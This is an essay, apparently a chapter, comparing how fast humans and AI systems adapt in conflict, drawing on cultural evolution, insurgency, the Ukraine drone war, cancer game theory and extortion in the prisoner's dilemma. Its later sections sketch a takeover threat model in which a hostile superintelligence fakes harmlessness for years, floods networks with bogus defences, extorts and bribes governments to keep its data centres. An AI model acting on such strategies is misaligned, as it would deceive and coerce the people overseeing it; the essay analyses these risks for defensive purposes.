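Culture is the information that people acquire from one another by teaching, imitation or writing. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) gives two reasons to expect culture to change faster than genes. People can improve a tool on purpose instead of waiting for a lucky accident, and they can learn from anyone, including people their own age, whereas genes pass only from parent to child. A third difference, which may matter even more when people are under attack, is that those who lack a good defence can copy it, so it can become common without anyone having to die.

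The Price equation allows for adaptation without genetic change. Suppose half of a village boils its drinking water and then persuades the other half to do so. If everyone has the same number of children, the equation's selection term is zero. The rise from 50 to 100 per cent in the share who boil their water comes entirely from the second term, which covers changes during copying.

Copying can also be fast. If one person discovered a defence and everyone who knew it taught one new person each week, all eight billion people would know it in about 33 weeks. A genetic variant that doubled the number of its carriers' children would take 1,900 years to spread as far. Real ideas spread less smoothly, because people distrust them, lack the materials to use them, or mostly meet others who already know them.

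Perreault tested whether culture really changes faster by comparing 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 in animals. The artefact data included the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the depth of pit houses. The animal data came from living populations and fossils. Perreault measured both in darwins:

rate = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes of the thing being measured at the start and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. Both kinds of change look slower when measured over longer periods, partly because increases and decreases cancel out, so a fair comparison has to measure both over the same length of time.

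Over about a month, artefacts and animals changed equally fast. Over a year, artefacts changed about one and a half times as fast as animals, at 21,989 darwins against 14,707. Over 1,000 years they changed nearly six times as fast, at 349 darwins against 61. At those rates, an artefact's dimensions would typically change by 42 per cent in 1,000 years, and an animal's by 6 per cent. Artefacts also changed faster when Perreault measured change per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years.

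The lead over a single year is small, and a war with a superintelligence might not last that long. Perreault thinks the archaeological record probably misses the fastest cultural changes, because archaeologists who find a sudden change often cannot tell whether people altered their habits or newcomers replaced them. The study also covers only simple measurements of old objects, and may not apply to institutions or modern technology. Some traditions hardly change. Japanese swordsmiths, for example, followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

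A later study by the biologist Armand Leroi's team found that modern cultural products changed at about the same pace as animal populations. The study left out computers and mobile phones, and Leroi told Inside Science that computers would almost certainly be evolving very fast by comparison. Perreault objected that the animals in the study had generations of about a year, and that culture should be compared with a species that breeds as slowly as people do. His objection is a good one if the aim is to learn what culture has added to human evolution, but in a conflict people have to change faster than their actual opponent, no matter how quickly it breeds.

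None of these studies measured adaptation under threat. Soldiers who keep losing vehicles have an urgent reason to adapt, which a potter whose pots were slightly too thick did not have.

### Insurgents and armies

In *Darwinian Selection in Asymmetric Warfare* (2009), the political scientist Dominic Johnson argues that the weaker side in a war often adapts faster because the stronger side puts it under harder selection. American forces in Iraq killed or captured many more insurgents than they lost soldiers. Careless insurgents were more likely to die, and new recruits learned from the survivors. The insurgents were also more varied, since about 10 per cent came from other countries and they followed no common rulebook. They fought on home ground for as long as the war lasted and posted tactical advice online. American soldiers used similar weapons and methods to one another, served short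 tours and took much of their local knowledge home with them.

Each side repeatedly adapted to the other's tactics. When insurgents used roadside bombs, American troops bolted metal plates onto their vehicles. Insurgents then built bombs that could penetrate armour, and the Americans brought in vehicles with V-shaped hulls that deflected the blast. When insurgents learned to shoot down helicopters, the helicopters began flying at night. An American air force officer in Afghanistan told Johnson that the enemy needed only 14 days to adapt to a new tactic and attack in a different way.

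That figure is one officer's estimate for a given area. Johnson's broader evidence is also indirect. Between 2003 and 2006, the number of insurgents killed or captured for each American soldier killed in Iraq did not clearly improve, although the Americans had sent more troops. This fits an arms race in which both sides improved, but it could have other causes, such as more dangerous missions. Johnson says the idea still needs quantitative tests, and recognises that a stronger army can beat an improving enemy if it kills fighters faster than recruits replace them.

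Each side in a war can change because its people learn or because they are replaced. Briefing slides quoted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) say that security forces mainly adapt, while insurgents mainly evolve as groups lose leaders and replace them. Tightly organised insurgent groups may adapt more deliberately. An army that kills the least able leaders can leave its enemy with better ones, but the enemy may also learn from a battle in which no leaders died.

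In a war with a superintelligence, people would resemble the insurgents in having many separate groups, local knowledge and more at stake. But much of the American army's slowness came from rotating its people, which an AI would not need to do. Johnson describes officials in Iraq who took months to become good at their jobs and then left. An AI could keep records of every encounter and use them in the next. Insurgents can also win by waiting for a foreign army to go home, but a superintelligence might have nowhere else to go.

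### Measures and countermeasures in Ukraine

The drone war between Russia and Ukraine offers better data on conflict in which both sides adapt deliberately. Honcharuk (2026), in *Winning Time*, suggests measuring an advantage by how long the enemy takes to field a working countermeasure after a new weapon reaches the front. A unit that updates its tactics and technology every six weeks will repeatedly surprise one that updates once a year. Honcharuk helped build Ukraine's drone forces, so he has reason to emphasise speed, but he acknowledges that a slower side can compensate with greater numbers, as Russia does.

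Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* describes several of these cycles, based on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and engineers. Most small drones are controlled by radio, so defenders try to jam their signals. In 2023 the drones used two main frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and the jammers at the front could not cover them all.

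In March 2024 a Ukrainian radio expert documented Russian drones that received their commands through a thin glass fibre, which jammers cannot affect. Ukrainians copied the technique within a week. Yet a Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that it had already made a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost 1,000 dollars. Large-scale production of the fibre began only in 2024 and 2025. Soldiers eventually found that they could simply shoot the drones down with shotguns.

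Long-range drones change more slowly than small ones. Their makers need four to six weeks for a major modification, although they make smaller changes all the time. One soldier told Molloy that the race changes weekly and that units must rapidly share methods that work.

The contest over jet-powered drones shows how long a countermeasure can take to work on a large scale. In the spring of 2026, Ukraine used growing numbers of small interceptor drones against Russia's slower propeller-driven attack drones. Russia responded with jets, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). A Ukrainian air force spokesman similarly told Janes of a fivefold increase in one month. Ukraine shot down a smaller share of the drones, and Harasym and colleagues blame its leaders for failing to anticipate the change.

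Ukraine then improved its defences. It stopped 50 to 60 per cent of the jets in the summer, 66 per cent in October and 77.4 per cent in the last full week of November, according to Ukrainian military figures reported in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). The rate varies from week to week, but the defenders improved considerably in about five months while under almost nightly attack.

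But Russia was also launching many more jets. At the summer interception rates, between 600 and 750 of July's 1,500 would have got through. In that November week Russia launched 1,126 jets, and 255 got through. At that pace, about 1,100 would get through in a month. Ukraine's defence had improved, but it faced more successful attacks. A defender that adapts will still face more successful attacks if the attacker increases its numbers faster than the defender reduces the attacker's success rate.

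Some measures also go unanswered for a long time. RSIS (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Russia's jamming had failed to keep up with Ukrainian drones that use AI to guide themselves, because they need no radio link to an operator. Improvements like these have helped reverse recent Russian gains, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. In *Exploring military UAV innovation strategies*, Chen (2026) expects any military innovation to lose its advantage quickly as the enemy adapts, but offers this as a hypothesis for later research. The war so far suggests that the enemy can take anywhere from a week to more than a year to adapt.

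### What people need in order to adapt

People can learn from an attack only if somebody survives it and works out what happened. Survivors then have to tell others, someone has to make new equipment, and enough people have to receive it before the next attack. Failure at any step can stop the process.

Even well-equipped armies struggle with the early steps. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, nobody in the American military systematically checks whether its anti-drone systems still work against an enemy that adapts after every engagement, and the army centre responsible for spreading lessons takes months to do so.

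Production is often slower than invention, as it was with the fibre-optic drones. Both Russia and Ukraine bought spools of fibre from China, which was not under attack. Ukraine also had allies with factories and laboratories outside the war. If a superintelligence attacked all of humanity, people would have no neutral country to buy from.

Timing can matter as much as speed. Suppose an enemy introduces a new weapon every I weeks, and people need T weeks to deploy a countermeasure. If T is shorter than I, people have no countermeasure to the newest weapon for a fraction T/I of the time. If T is longer, they never have one.

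For example, suppose people need six weeks to develop a defence against each new weapon, and the weapon kills 5 per cent of the population each week until then. If the enemy introduces one new weapon a year, people are defenceless for six weeks and about 74 per cent survive the year. If the enemy introduces one every six weeks, people adapt just as fast but are defenceless all year, and only about 7 per cent survive. The calculation assumes that old defences keep working against old weapons, so in practice people might do worse.

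### How AI systems adapt

An AI agent can adapt within a task. If a program it has written fails, the agent can read the error message, change the code and try again within seconds or minutes. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a new copy will lack what the first one learned unless the agent or someone else saves a record. Agents can also share such records with each other, as the OpenAI agents in the hacking tests did through their makeshift message board.

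Developers can make a model's learning last by training it further. Training a small adapter may take hours or days, while a large new model usually takes months to train and test. In either case, the developer needs a way to tell good results from bad. An AI can practise programming quickly because a computer can run each program and check the result. It would learn much more slowly on tasks where each attempt required a month-long experiment or where failures were rare and hard to notice.

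AI has a greater advantage in sharing what it has learned, because a trained model can be copied, while people each have to learn a skill separately. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and a connection of 100 gigabits a second could send it in about 80 seconds. Every computer that received the file could then run a copy with the same skills, which is the inheritance of acquired traits that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe.

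Copies can also gather experience at the same time. A million copies working for one hour each would accumulate about 114 years of experience. Developers, or an AI that had taken over their role, could use the best results to train the next version. Much of the experience would be repetitive, and training on new material can damage old skills, so the result would be less useful than 114 years of varied work. Even so, people cannot combine their experience in this way.

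Developers also use AI to write code, produce training examples and run experiments for later models. Epoch AI's estimate implies that the cost of a given level of performance halves about every three months. Progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research, at least until researchers run short of chips or have to wait for experiments.

Military planners already expect AI to speed up war. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, describes the drone war as a step towards "hyperwar", in which AI and autonomous weapons run the cycle of observing, deciding and acting at machine speed. But faster decisions shorten only part of the cycle. Suppose people take two weeks to design a new weapon and four weeks to build it. An AI that thought 50 times as fast would design it in less than seven hours, but the whole process would still take just over four weeks. A computer virus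 with the same design time would be ready the same day, because it needs no factory.

A superintelligence's advantage in speed would therefore be greatest when it used software, persuasion or existing equipment. The advantage would be smaller if it had to build weapons, particularly while people still controlled the factories. It might speed up production, though, by designing weapons that were easy to make or by automating their manufacture.

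### People against machines at Go

People have sometimes adapted to an AI that played better than they did. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Moreira Tomei, 2025) describes how this happened in the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in a match where it made a move that no professional would have expected. Lee won the fourth game with a risky strategy and an unexpected move of his own.

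Later, researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR AI trained an AI to look for weaknesses in Go programs that were better than any human player. It found a way to exploit the programs' style of play. The researchers taught this method to amateurs, who then beat the programs.

In both cases people benefited from an opponent that stayed the same while they learned about it. AlphaGo did not retrain between games, and the programs that lost to amateurs were also fixed. Like penicillin, these programs were designed in advance and could not adapt as their opponents did. The examples show that a stronger player can have weaknesses that weaker players can learn to exploit, but an AI that studied each defeat and retrained might soon fix them.

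Chatbot users and developers are in a similar contest. Users write prompts that get past a chatbot's safety rules, developers change the model to block those prompts, and users find new ones. Frisch and colleagues suggest that contests like this could end in a lasting stalemate. Because people are adapting on both sides, this contest gives little indication of how fast an AI could repair its own weaknesses.

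### Cycle times compared

The table gives typical times for the processes above. The times for AI are rough figures for present systems, and a superintelligence might be much faster.

| Side | Process | Time | How the result spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Genetic change | 28 years per generation | From parents to children |
| Humanity | Antibody improvement | About a day per cell division; weeks for a much better antibody | It stays in one body |
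| Humanity | Insurgents' response to a new tactic | 14 days, by one officer's estimate | Training and online advice |
| Humanity | Copying a known drone technology | One week for fibre-optic drones, but much longer to produce them in quantity | Observation and manufacture |
| Humanity | Major changes to long-range drones | 4 to 6 weeks | Manufacture |
| Humanity | Improving defences against jet-powered drones | About 5 months to go from roughly half to three-quarters intercepted | Manufacture and training |
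| AI | Learning within a task | Seconds to minutes | Saved records and messages |
| AI | Training an adapter | Hours to days | Copying a small file |
| AI | Training a large new model | Months | Copying a large file |
| AI | Sending a finished model to another data centre | Minutes on a fast connection | The new copy has all the same skills |

People sometimes adapt faster than AI. The Ukrainians who copied the fibre-optic drone in a week took less time than any company takes to train a large new model. But during the months it takes to train a new model, AI can revise a plan in minutes and train an adapter overnight. People also combine fast and slow methods, but even their fast ones take days or weeks when many people have to learn something.

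### What optimists and pessimists infer

Optimists can fairly answer the argument from slow breeding by pointing out that people do not depend on genetic change to adapt. Their immune systems evolve within days, and they can copy a successful defence without waiting for natural selection to spread it. Mammoths could do little of this when they faced human hunters. If a superintelligence relied on weapons that took months to build, people might develop defences in time, as Ukraine partly did against the jet-powered drones.

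Pessimists reply that AI uses the same shortcuts. It can vary its methods on purpose, copy whatever works and discard failures without losing the system that tried them. It also copies faster and more accurately than people do. Because AI also learns, culture gives people no advantage over it comparable to the great advantage they gained over animals without culture.

A hostile AI could also attack people's ability to adapt. The human immunodeficiency virus (HIV) does this to the immune system. It infects helper T cells, whose signals B cells need in order to multiply in germinal centres. The patient may still have many healthy B cells, but without enough helper T cells, those B cells cannot respond well to new infections. Similarly, if an AI disabled the internet and telephone networks, many people might discover good defences that never reached anyone else.

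Losing communications would slow cultural adaptation without stopping it. In the earlier example, a defence reached everyone in 33 weeks because each person taught one other person a week. If people could teach only one other person a year, it would take 33 years. Some communication can also survive an enemy's efforts to prevent it. When jamming cut off ground radios in Ukraine, soldiers used drones as relays, and they controlled drones through fibre-optic cables instead of by radio. But a superintelligence might leave the networks running and fill them with convincing reports of defences that did not work. People would then copy failed defences as readily as successful ones.

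### AI allies

Perhaps the best reason for optimism, and one that Boudry shares, is that people could use AI systems that remained under their control to detect attacks, repair software and design defences, so they would not have to rely on human speed. This is already happening on a small scale. FAR AI's system found the weakness that allowed amateurs to beat stronger Go programs, and AI guidance has helped Ukrainian drones get past Russian jamming.

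Frisch and colleagues suggest, drawing on Van Valen, that whether humans go extinct might depend less on what AI can do than on how people, AI and other technology evolve together. This might be true if people had AI allies, because a hostile system would then face humans alongside other AI systems, many of which could learn as quickly as it did.

The allies might not need to be as capable as the hostile AI. The Go example shows that a specialised system can find a flaw in a stronger player. But FAR AI's system could play any number of games against its target, and people might have no safe way to practise against a real superintelligence. The allies would also need enough chips and electricity, which the hostile AI might try to take or destroy.

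Human supervision could remove much of a friendly AI's advantage in speed. Suppose the AI needed one hour to design a defence and people needed three days to approve it. An enemy that changed its attack every day would always be ahead. People could let the AI act without approval, as many already let antivirus software install updates automatically, but they would then have little chance to stop it if it made a serious mistake or turned against them.

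The immune system faces a similar problem. Mutation in a germinal centre can produce antibodies that attack a person's own tissues, and several per cent of people have an autoimmune disease. As a safeguard, a B cell usually cannot keep multiplying in a germinal centre unless helper T cells also respond to what it has captured. The T cells help control which B cells multiply without slowing mutation. People could similarly let some allied AI systems develop defences quickly while separate systems decided which ones to spread. This would work only if the systems that checked the defences did not share the faults of those that designed them.

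## Opponents that can model each other

Opponent modelling means predicting what an adversary will do by representing its aims, beliefs and methods. People and a superintelligence could each do this to the other, which would make bluffing and bargaining possible. Neither happens between a doctor and a patient's bacteria. The gonococcus, for example, cannot represent the chemists who develop drugs against it, so it cannot predict which drug they will try next.

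### What foresight gains against a blind adapter

A population evolving under natural selection adapts to present conditions, whatever comes next. Suppose a planner chooses an action x, and the opponent then adapts until it reaches its best response, R(x). The planner's payoff, f, depends on both. Without foresight, the planner would treat the opponent's present behaviour as fixed and choose the best action against it. If both sides keep adjusting like this, they may reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices (x*, y*) that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. A planner with foresight instead chooses the x that maximises

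f(x, R(x))

This planner can do at least as well as at the Nash equilibrium, because it can always choose x*, and the opponent would respond with y*. It does better if some other action leads the opponent to a response that leaves the planner better off. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the planner as the leader and the opponent as the follower.

Foresight can help more over several moves. Suppose a patient has a million ordinary bacteria and one mutant. Under drug A, the ordinary cells halve in number each generation and the mutants double. Drug B does nothing to ordinary cells but kills 99.9 per cent of the mutants each generation. Neither drug alone would cure the patient. But after 25 generations of drug A, the ordinary cells are probably gone and there are about 34 million mutants. Drug B would probably eliminate those in four generations. A doctor who looked only at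 the number of bacteria might have given up on drug A, because it left 34 times as many as at the start.

Sandholm (2015), in *Steering Evolution Strategically*, calls such a state a trap and proposes that computers search for treatments that lead diseases into one. A program would treat medicine as a game in which the doctor chooses drugs and tests, the disease mutates, and chance affects the results. Poker programs already solve games with hidden information, and their methods might work here. The safest plan assumes that the disease will always make the worst possible move for the patient. It needs no statistical model of the disease, but it is too cautious, because a virus does not plan. The program could instead predict the likely mutations and exploit them. A compromise would exploit these predictions as far as possible while limiting the harm to the patient if they were wrong.

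Sandholm called this a "wild idea" and had not tried it on a real disease. Kroer and Sandholm's later paper, *Sequential Planning for Steering Immune System Adaptation*, used a computer to plan a sequence of treatments for a simulated immune system. This evidence is limited, because a plan that works in a simulation may fail in a patient.

A superintelligence could set the same sort of trap for people who responded only to the latest danger. People who fled one attack might all gather where the next could reach them. Unlike bacteria, they could suspect this and keep some of the group elsewhere.

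### The physician and the tumour

Cancer doctors have taken the idea further. Staňková, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Cancer Treatment Using Game Theory*, describe treatment as a game with the physician as leader and the tumour as follower. The physician moves first and can anticipate the response, whereas cancer cells cannot adapt to a drug that nobody has given yet. In their model, a treated tumour settles at the size

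N/K = 1 − u_C − u_T/(r(k + b·u_C))

where N is the number of cancer cells, K the most the body can support, u_T the dose, u_C the cells' resistance and r their growth rate. The cells have some tolerance of the drug, k, before they evolve any resistance, and b measures how much protection resistance adds. Resistance also slows growth, so selection favours a moderate amount of it:

u_C = √(u_T/(rb)) − k/b

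The tumour's size after it has evolved is therefore

N/K = 1 + k/b − 2√(u_T/(rb))

For example, when r = 1, k = 1 and b = 10, raising the dose from 0.4 to 0.9 would shrink the tumour from 60 per cent of its maximum size to 10 per cent if the cells could not evolve. Once they evolve, the same increase shrinks it only from 70 per cent to 50 per cent. A physician who foresaw this might decide that the smaller reduction did not justify the extra side effects.

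Staňková and colleagues say that most treatment of advanced cancer wastes the physician's advantage. Doctors typically keep giving the same drug at the highest tolerable dose and change it only when the tumour grows again, so cells that adapt to today's treatment are also adapting to next month's. By waiting for the tumour to grow, the physician becomes the follower. They compare the physician to a dog that runs straight at a squirrel and ends up following it to a tree, whereas a coyote runs to the tree first.

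One way to keep the lead is to stop treatment early. In a simulation of prostate cancer, the physician gives a drug until the tumour has shrunk by half and then withdraws it. The remaining sensitive cells grow faster than the resistant ones and crowd them out, so the drug works again next time. Fessl's *Beating cancer at its own game* reports that a pilot trial of such drug holidays in advanced prostate cancer gave encouraging early signs. Physicians can also give short courses of two drugs to find out how many cells resist each. Something like a trap has even occurred naturally, since small cell lung cancers that had evolved resistance to immunotherapy responded much better to later chemotherapy.

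Steering of this kind requires a good estimate of how the opponent will respond. If the opponent has no possible defence, steering is unnecessary and the largest dose is best. A superintelligence with a weapon that nobody could survive, for example, would not need to outmanoeuvre anyone.

Doctors have usually been intelligent followers in treating gonorrhoea, changing drugs only after resistance had spread. The gonococcus's survival therefore shows little about how it would fare against an opponent that made full use of its foresight. Fields Institute's *(R)evolutionary therapies* makes the same criticism of cancer treatment and extends the leader's approach to pests and other evolving populations.

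Steering also works on software that learns. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) describes a mediator that makes recommendations to computer players while they learn from their own results. One test was the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best if both go after the stag. The players gradually moved to that outcome. This was an easy case, because neither hunter gains by abandoning the stag once the other has committed to it.

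### Extortion in a repeated game

The prisoner's dilemma shows what happens when one player understands the game and the other only adapts. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other for earlier moves.

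People had long assumed that neither player could force an unfair division. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one can. Their player X chooses an extortion factor, here 3, and needs to remember only the last round:

| Last round | X's points | Y's points | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
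| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These odd-looking numbers come from a simple rule. After each round, X changes her chance of cooperating by

[(X's points − 1) − 3(Y's points − 1)]/26

If both cooperated, for example, the change is (2 − 6)/26, which takes her from certain cooperation to 22/26, or 11/13. A simple proof in Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, explains why this works. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so over a long game the increases and decreases must cancel out. The expression in the square brackets must therefore average zero, whatever Y does. If s_X and s_Y are the average scores, then

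s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1)

If both players always defected, each would average 1 point per round. X's gain above that baseline is always three times Y's. Y can raise his score only by cooperating more, which raises X's score three times as fast. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages about 3.73 points, while Y averages about 1.91. If both always cooperated, each would average 3.

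Press and Dyson call Y an evolutionary player if he adjusts his strategy to raise his own score without considering X's aims. They simulated ten such players against an extortion factor of 5. Each improved his score in small steps, and every one ended up giving X the most she could get, 3.94 points to his 1.59. A longer memory would not have helped him. Adapting faster is usually an advantage in an arms race, but here it would only have brought him to that outcome sooner.

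### When refusing works

If Y sees the scheme, he can instead stop cooperating and hold out for better terms. His average score falls from 1.91 to 1, but X's falls from 3.73 to 1, so she loses three times as much. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. If both players understand extortion, they can agree to hold each other's score at 3.

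Refusal works only if X is paying attention and can change her mind. Dyson summed up the winning strategy as "go to lunch", according to Edge's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*. If X has left her strategy running and gone away, Y's resistance hurts them both and achieves nothing. An AI might do the same by handing its threats to a simple program that it could not stop. People might in turn bind themselves in advance never to give in. Whichever side committed first, and convinced the other that it had, would have the stronger position.

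People often give in to extortion in laboratory games. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) describes experiments in which people played against computers that used either extortion or a more generous strategy. Extortion earned the computer more when the game was long and people knew they were playing a machine. More than half of the extorting computers ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. One plausible reason is that people don't expect to shame a computer into being fair. The players had only small sums at stake, and people might resist more if they had more to lose.

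*Outlearning extortioners* (2023) looks for better replies to extortion. According to its full title, "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. A player who refuses to bend can make extortion unprofitable and teach the extortioner to stop, but only if the extortioner is also learning.

### Extortion in whole populations

Press and Dyson considered a single contest between two players. The biologists Adami and Hintze objected that an extortioner who can beat anyone may still die out in an evolving population. Successful extortioners multiply and start to meet each other, and when they do, each earns only 1 point a round. Cooperative players lose to extortioners but score far more against each other. Hilbe and colleagues report that Adami and Hintze tested this in simulated populations of 1,024, where strategies like extortion did not last.

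Hilbe and colleagues found the same in their simulations, except in very small populations. In one example, some players extort and the rest use a cooperative strategy, repeating a move that worked and changing one that did not. When two-fifths of the players use the cooperative strategy, they average 0.81 points against the extortioners' 0.45 in a very large population. In a population of five, the extortioners average 0.57 against 0.51, because nobody plays against himself and each extortioner therefore meets proportionally fewer other extortioners. In larger populations, extortion can still help cooperation get started by breaking up a population of pure defectors. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) similarly found that generous strategies, which forgive some defections, replace extortion in large populations.

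Extortion does much better between two separate populations, since extortioners on one side never have to play each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each with 20 symbionts (organisms that live in or on a host, often to the benefit of both). When the two evolved equally fast, both ended up always defecting. When the symbionts evolved 200 times as fast, they gained at first by exploiting their hosts. But each group of symbionts quickly adapted to its own host, so hosts that rewarded cooperation did better. Eventually the hosts became extortioners and gained more than ten times as much as the symbionts.

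This is an example of the Red King effect. The effect would probably not help humanity, as the slow host, against a hostile superintelligence that changes rapidly. It requires that both sides have something to gain from cooperation and that the faster side adapts blindly, as the symbionts did. A superintelligence could see what humanity was doing and refuse to go along with it.

The two-population result also has a worrying side. Adami and Hintze considered extortioners that recognise each other by a tag and cooperate. Within one species a cheat can imitate the tag, but AI systems and people are easy to tell apart. AI systems might therefore cooperate with one another while extorting humans, and people could not rely much on extortioners ruining each other.

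### Learning what the opponent wants

Extortion concerns a game that never changes, but Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, asked when players benefit from learning an opponent's preferences in changing games. In the simplest version of their model, two players choose left or right in turn, which leads to one of four outcomes. Each game's outcomes come at random from a pool that grows over time. Each player knows her own preferences but not her opponent's.

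A naive player has to learn how to play each new game by experience. A sophisticated player watches what her opponent chooses and learns which outcomes he prefers. With 100 outcomes, there are 100 million possible games but only 4,950 pairs of outcomes to compare, so she can soon predict what he will do in games that neither has played before.

Understanding an opponent's preferences helps most when new outcomes keep arriving, but not too fast for players to learn from them. In Robalino and Robson's model, players meet about M^α times before the next new outcome, where M is the size of the pool of outcomes. If α is below 1, outcomes arrive too fast for anyone to learn the opponent's preferences. If it is above 3, naive players eventually play nearly every game often enough to learn it. Between 1 and 3, the sophisticated players, who learn their opponents' preferences, take over the population,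 even if their extra thinking puts them at a small disadvantage.

People seem to learn this way. In *Applying "Theory of Mind"*, Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017) had people play a similar game in the laboratory and found that the players learned their opponents' preferences better than trial and error would explain. However, the players relied too much on their own games and neglected what they could have learned by watching others play.

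War with a superintelligence would create many new situations, so knowing what the AI wanted could be more useful than a long list of its past moves. The AI would start with an advantage, because language models train on much of what people have written about their wants and fears over thousands of years. Nobody has a comparable record of what a superintelligence wants.

The AI could also make people's record of its behavior misleading. In the model, players never gain by hiding their preferences, because each belongs to a large population and one player's choices hardly affect what others learn. Robalino and Robson note that a lone player might choose against her own preferences to mislead an opponent about how she will choose in later games. A single superintelligence that dealt with people repeatedly would be in this position, and it might give up small gains for years to look harmless.

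### Deceiving, threatening and dividing people

Modelling an opponent creates weaknesses as well as strengths. Robalino and Robson mention that vervet monkeys give a special cry when a leopard approaches. In fights between groups, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives this cry when there is no leopard, and all the monkeys scatter. The trick works because vervets know what the cry means. A drug cannot fool a gonococcus this way, because the bacterium has no beliefs.

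A confident but wrong prediction can be worse than none. If an attacker will strike one of two towns and the defenders can protect only one, choosing by coin toss will put them in the wrong place half the time, whatever the attacker does. If they instead trust a report that the attack will come in the north, they will always be right when the report is true and always wrong when the attacker planted it. They could limit the damage by guarding the north 70 per cent of the time, which would leave them wrong in 30 per cent of cases if the report is true and 70 per cent if it is false. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* proposes a method for making this choice based on how much a player trusts the prediction and how much risk it will accept. People who knew that a superintelligence was better at deception than they were at detecting it would have good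 reason to choose a cautious mixture.

Threats also work only on opponents that understand them. Nobody can deter a bacterium by threatening to punish it later, but a government might surrender a data centre if an AI threatened a city. An AI could also divide people by bribing some of them. A pathogen can't do this to a patient's cells, although they compete too. If the AI could survive on any three of ten data centres, each in a different country, it would need to win over only three governments. Each government might reason that if it refused the AI's offer, another would accept.

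The same abilities let people form alliances, agree in advance to reject such offers, bargain with an AI that wants something they control, and stockpile food and medicine before an attack. These are advantages over the gonococcus, but foresight helps people against a superintelligence only as far as they can predict it or at least keep it from predicting them.

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay on GreaterWrong, argues that people probably could not find much to exploit in an AI. According to the essay, an AI would need only slightly more reliable decisions than any group of people opposing it, not brilliant plans. In competitive games, experts win largely because they have stopped making mistakes that others can exploit. The essay gives the example of an imaginary video game in which every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. Eight such steps, roughly the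 gap between an average player and the best, would give odds of 6,561 to 1.

The calculation assumes that both sides start equal and play under fixed rules. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker player, and people would begin a conflict controlling most of the world's factories and power stations. Even a very strong player can have a blind spot, and amateurs have exploited one to beat the best Go programs. The essay is still right that a small advantage in each decision adds up, and a long conflict would involve many decisions.

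### How well AI predicts and persuades people

AI is already good at predicting how groups of people will respond. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. They asked GPT-4, a 2023 language model, to answer as various Americans would, and compared the results with what people had said. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Human forecasters did no better. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, warns that a system that predicts people's responses does not necessarily understand them. In a conflict this might not matter much, since one party can extort another without understanding them.

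Models predict human behaviour even better if developers train them on records of it. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained on data from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted human choices better than existing psychological theories did, including in tasks outside its training data. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), later projects have added social surveys and social media posts. In one of these, *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 people, which improved its predictions about studies that were not in the training data.

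Predicting one particular person is much harder. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on surveys, personal writing and experiments. Given some of a person's answers or writing, Chiron predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 50 per cent across 29 kinds of behaviour, compared with 39 to 42 per cent for leading general-purpose models. Its estimates of people's personality and mood had an average correlation of 0.39 with their own reports, which accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in those reports.

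Ye and colleagues also write that general-purpose models make people seem more alike than they are, fall back on stereotypes and exaggerate how strongly an experiment will affect people. Developers train chatbots to give answers that most users like, which may teach the chatbots typical opinions rather than unusual ones. An AI with these faults could choose a message that would sway most of a country and still misjudge the few people who resisted. Humanity would be unwise to rely on these faults, because Chiron has already corrected part of the problem and a superintelligence would presumably correct more.

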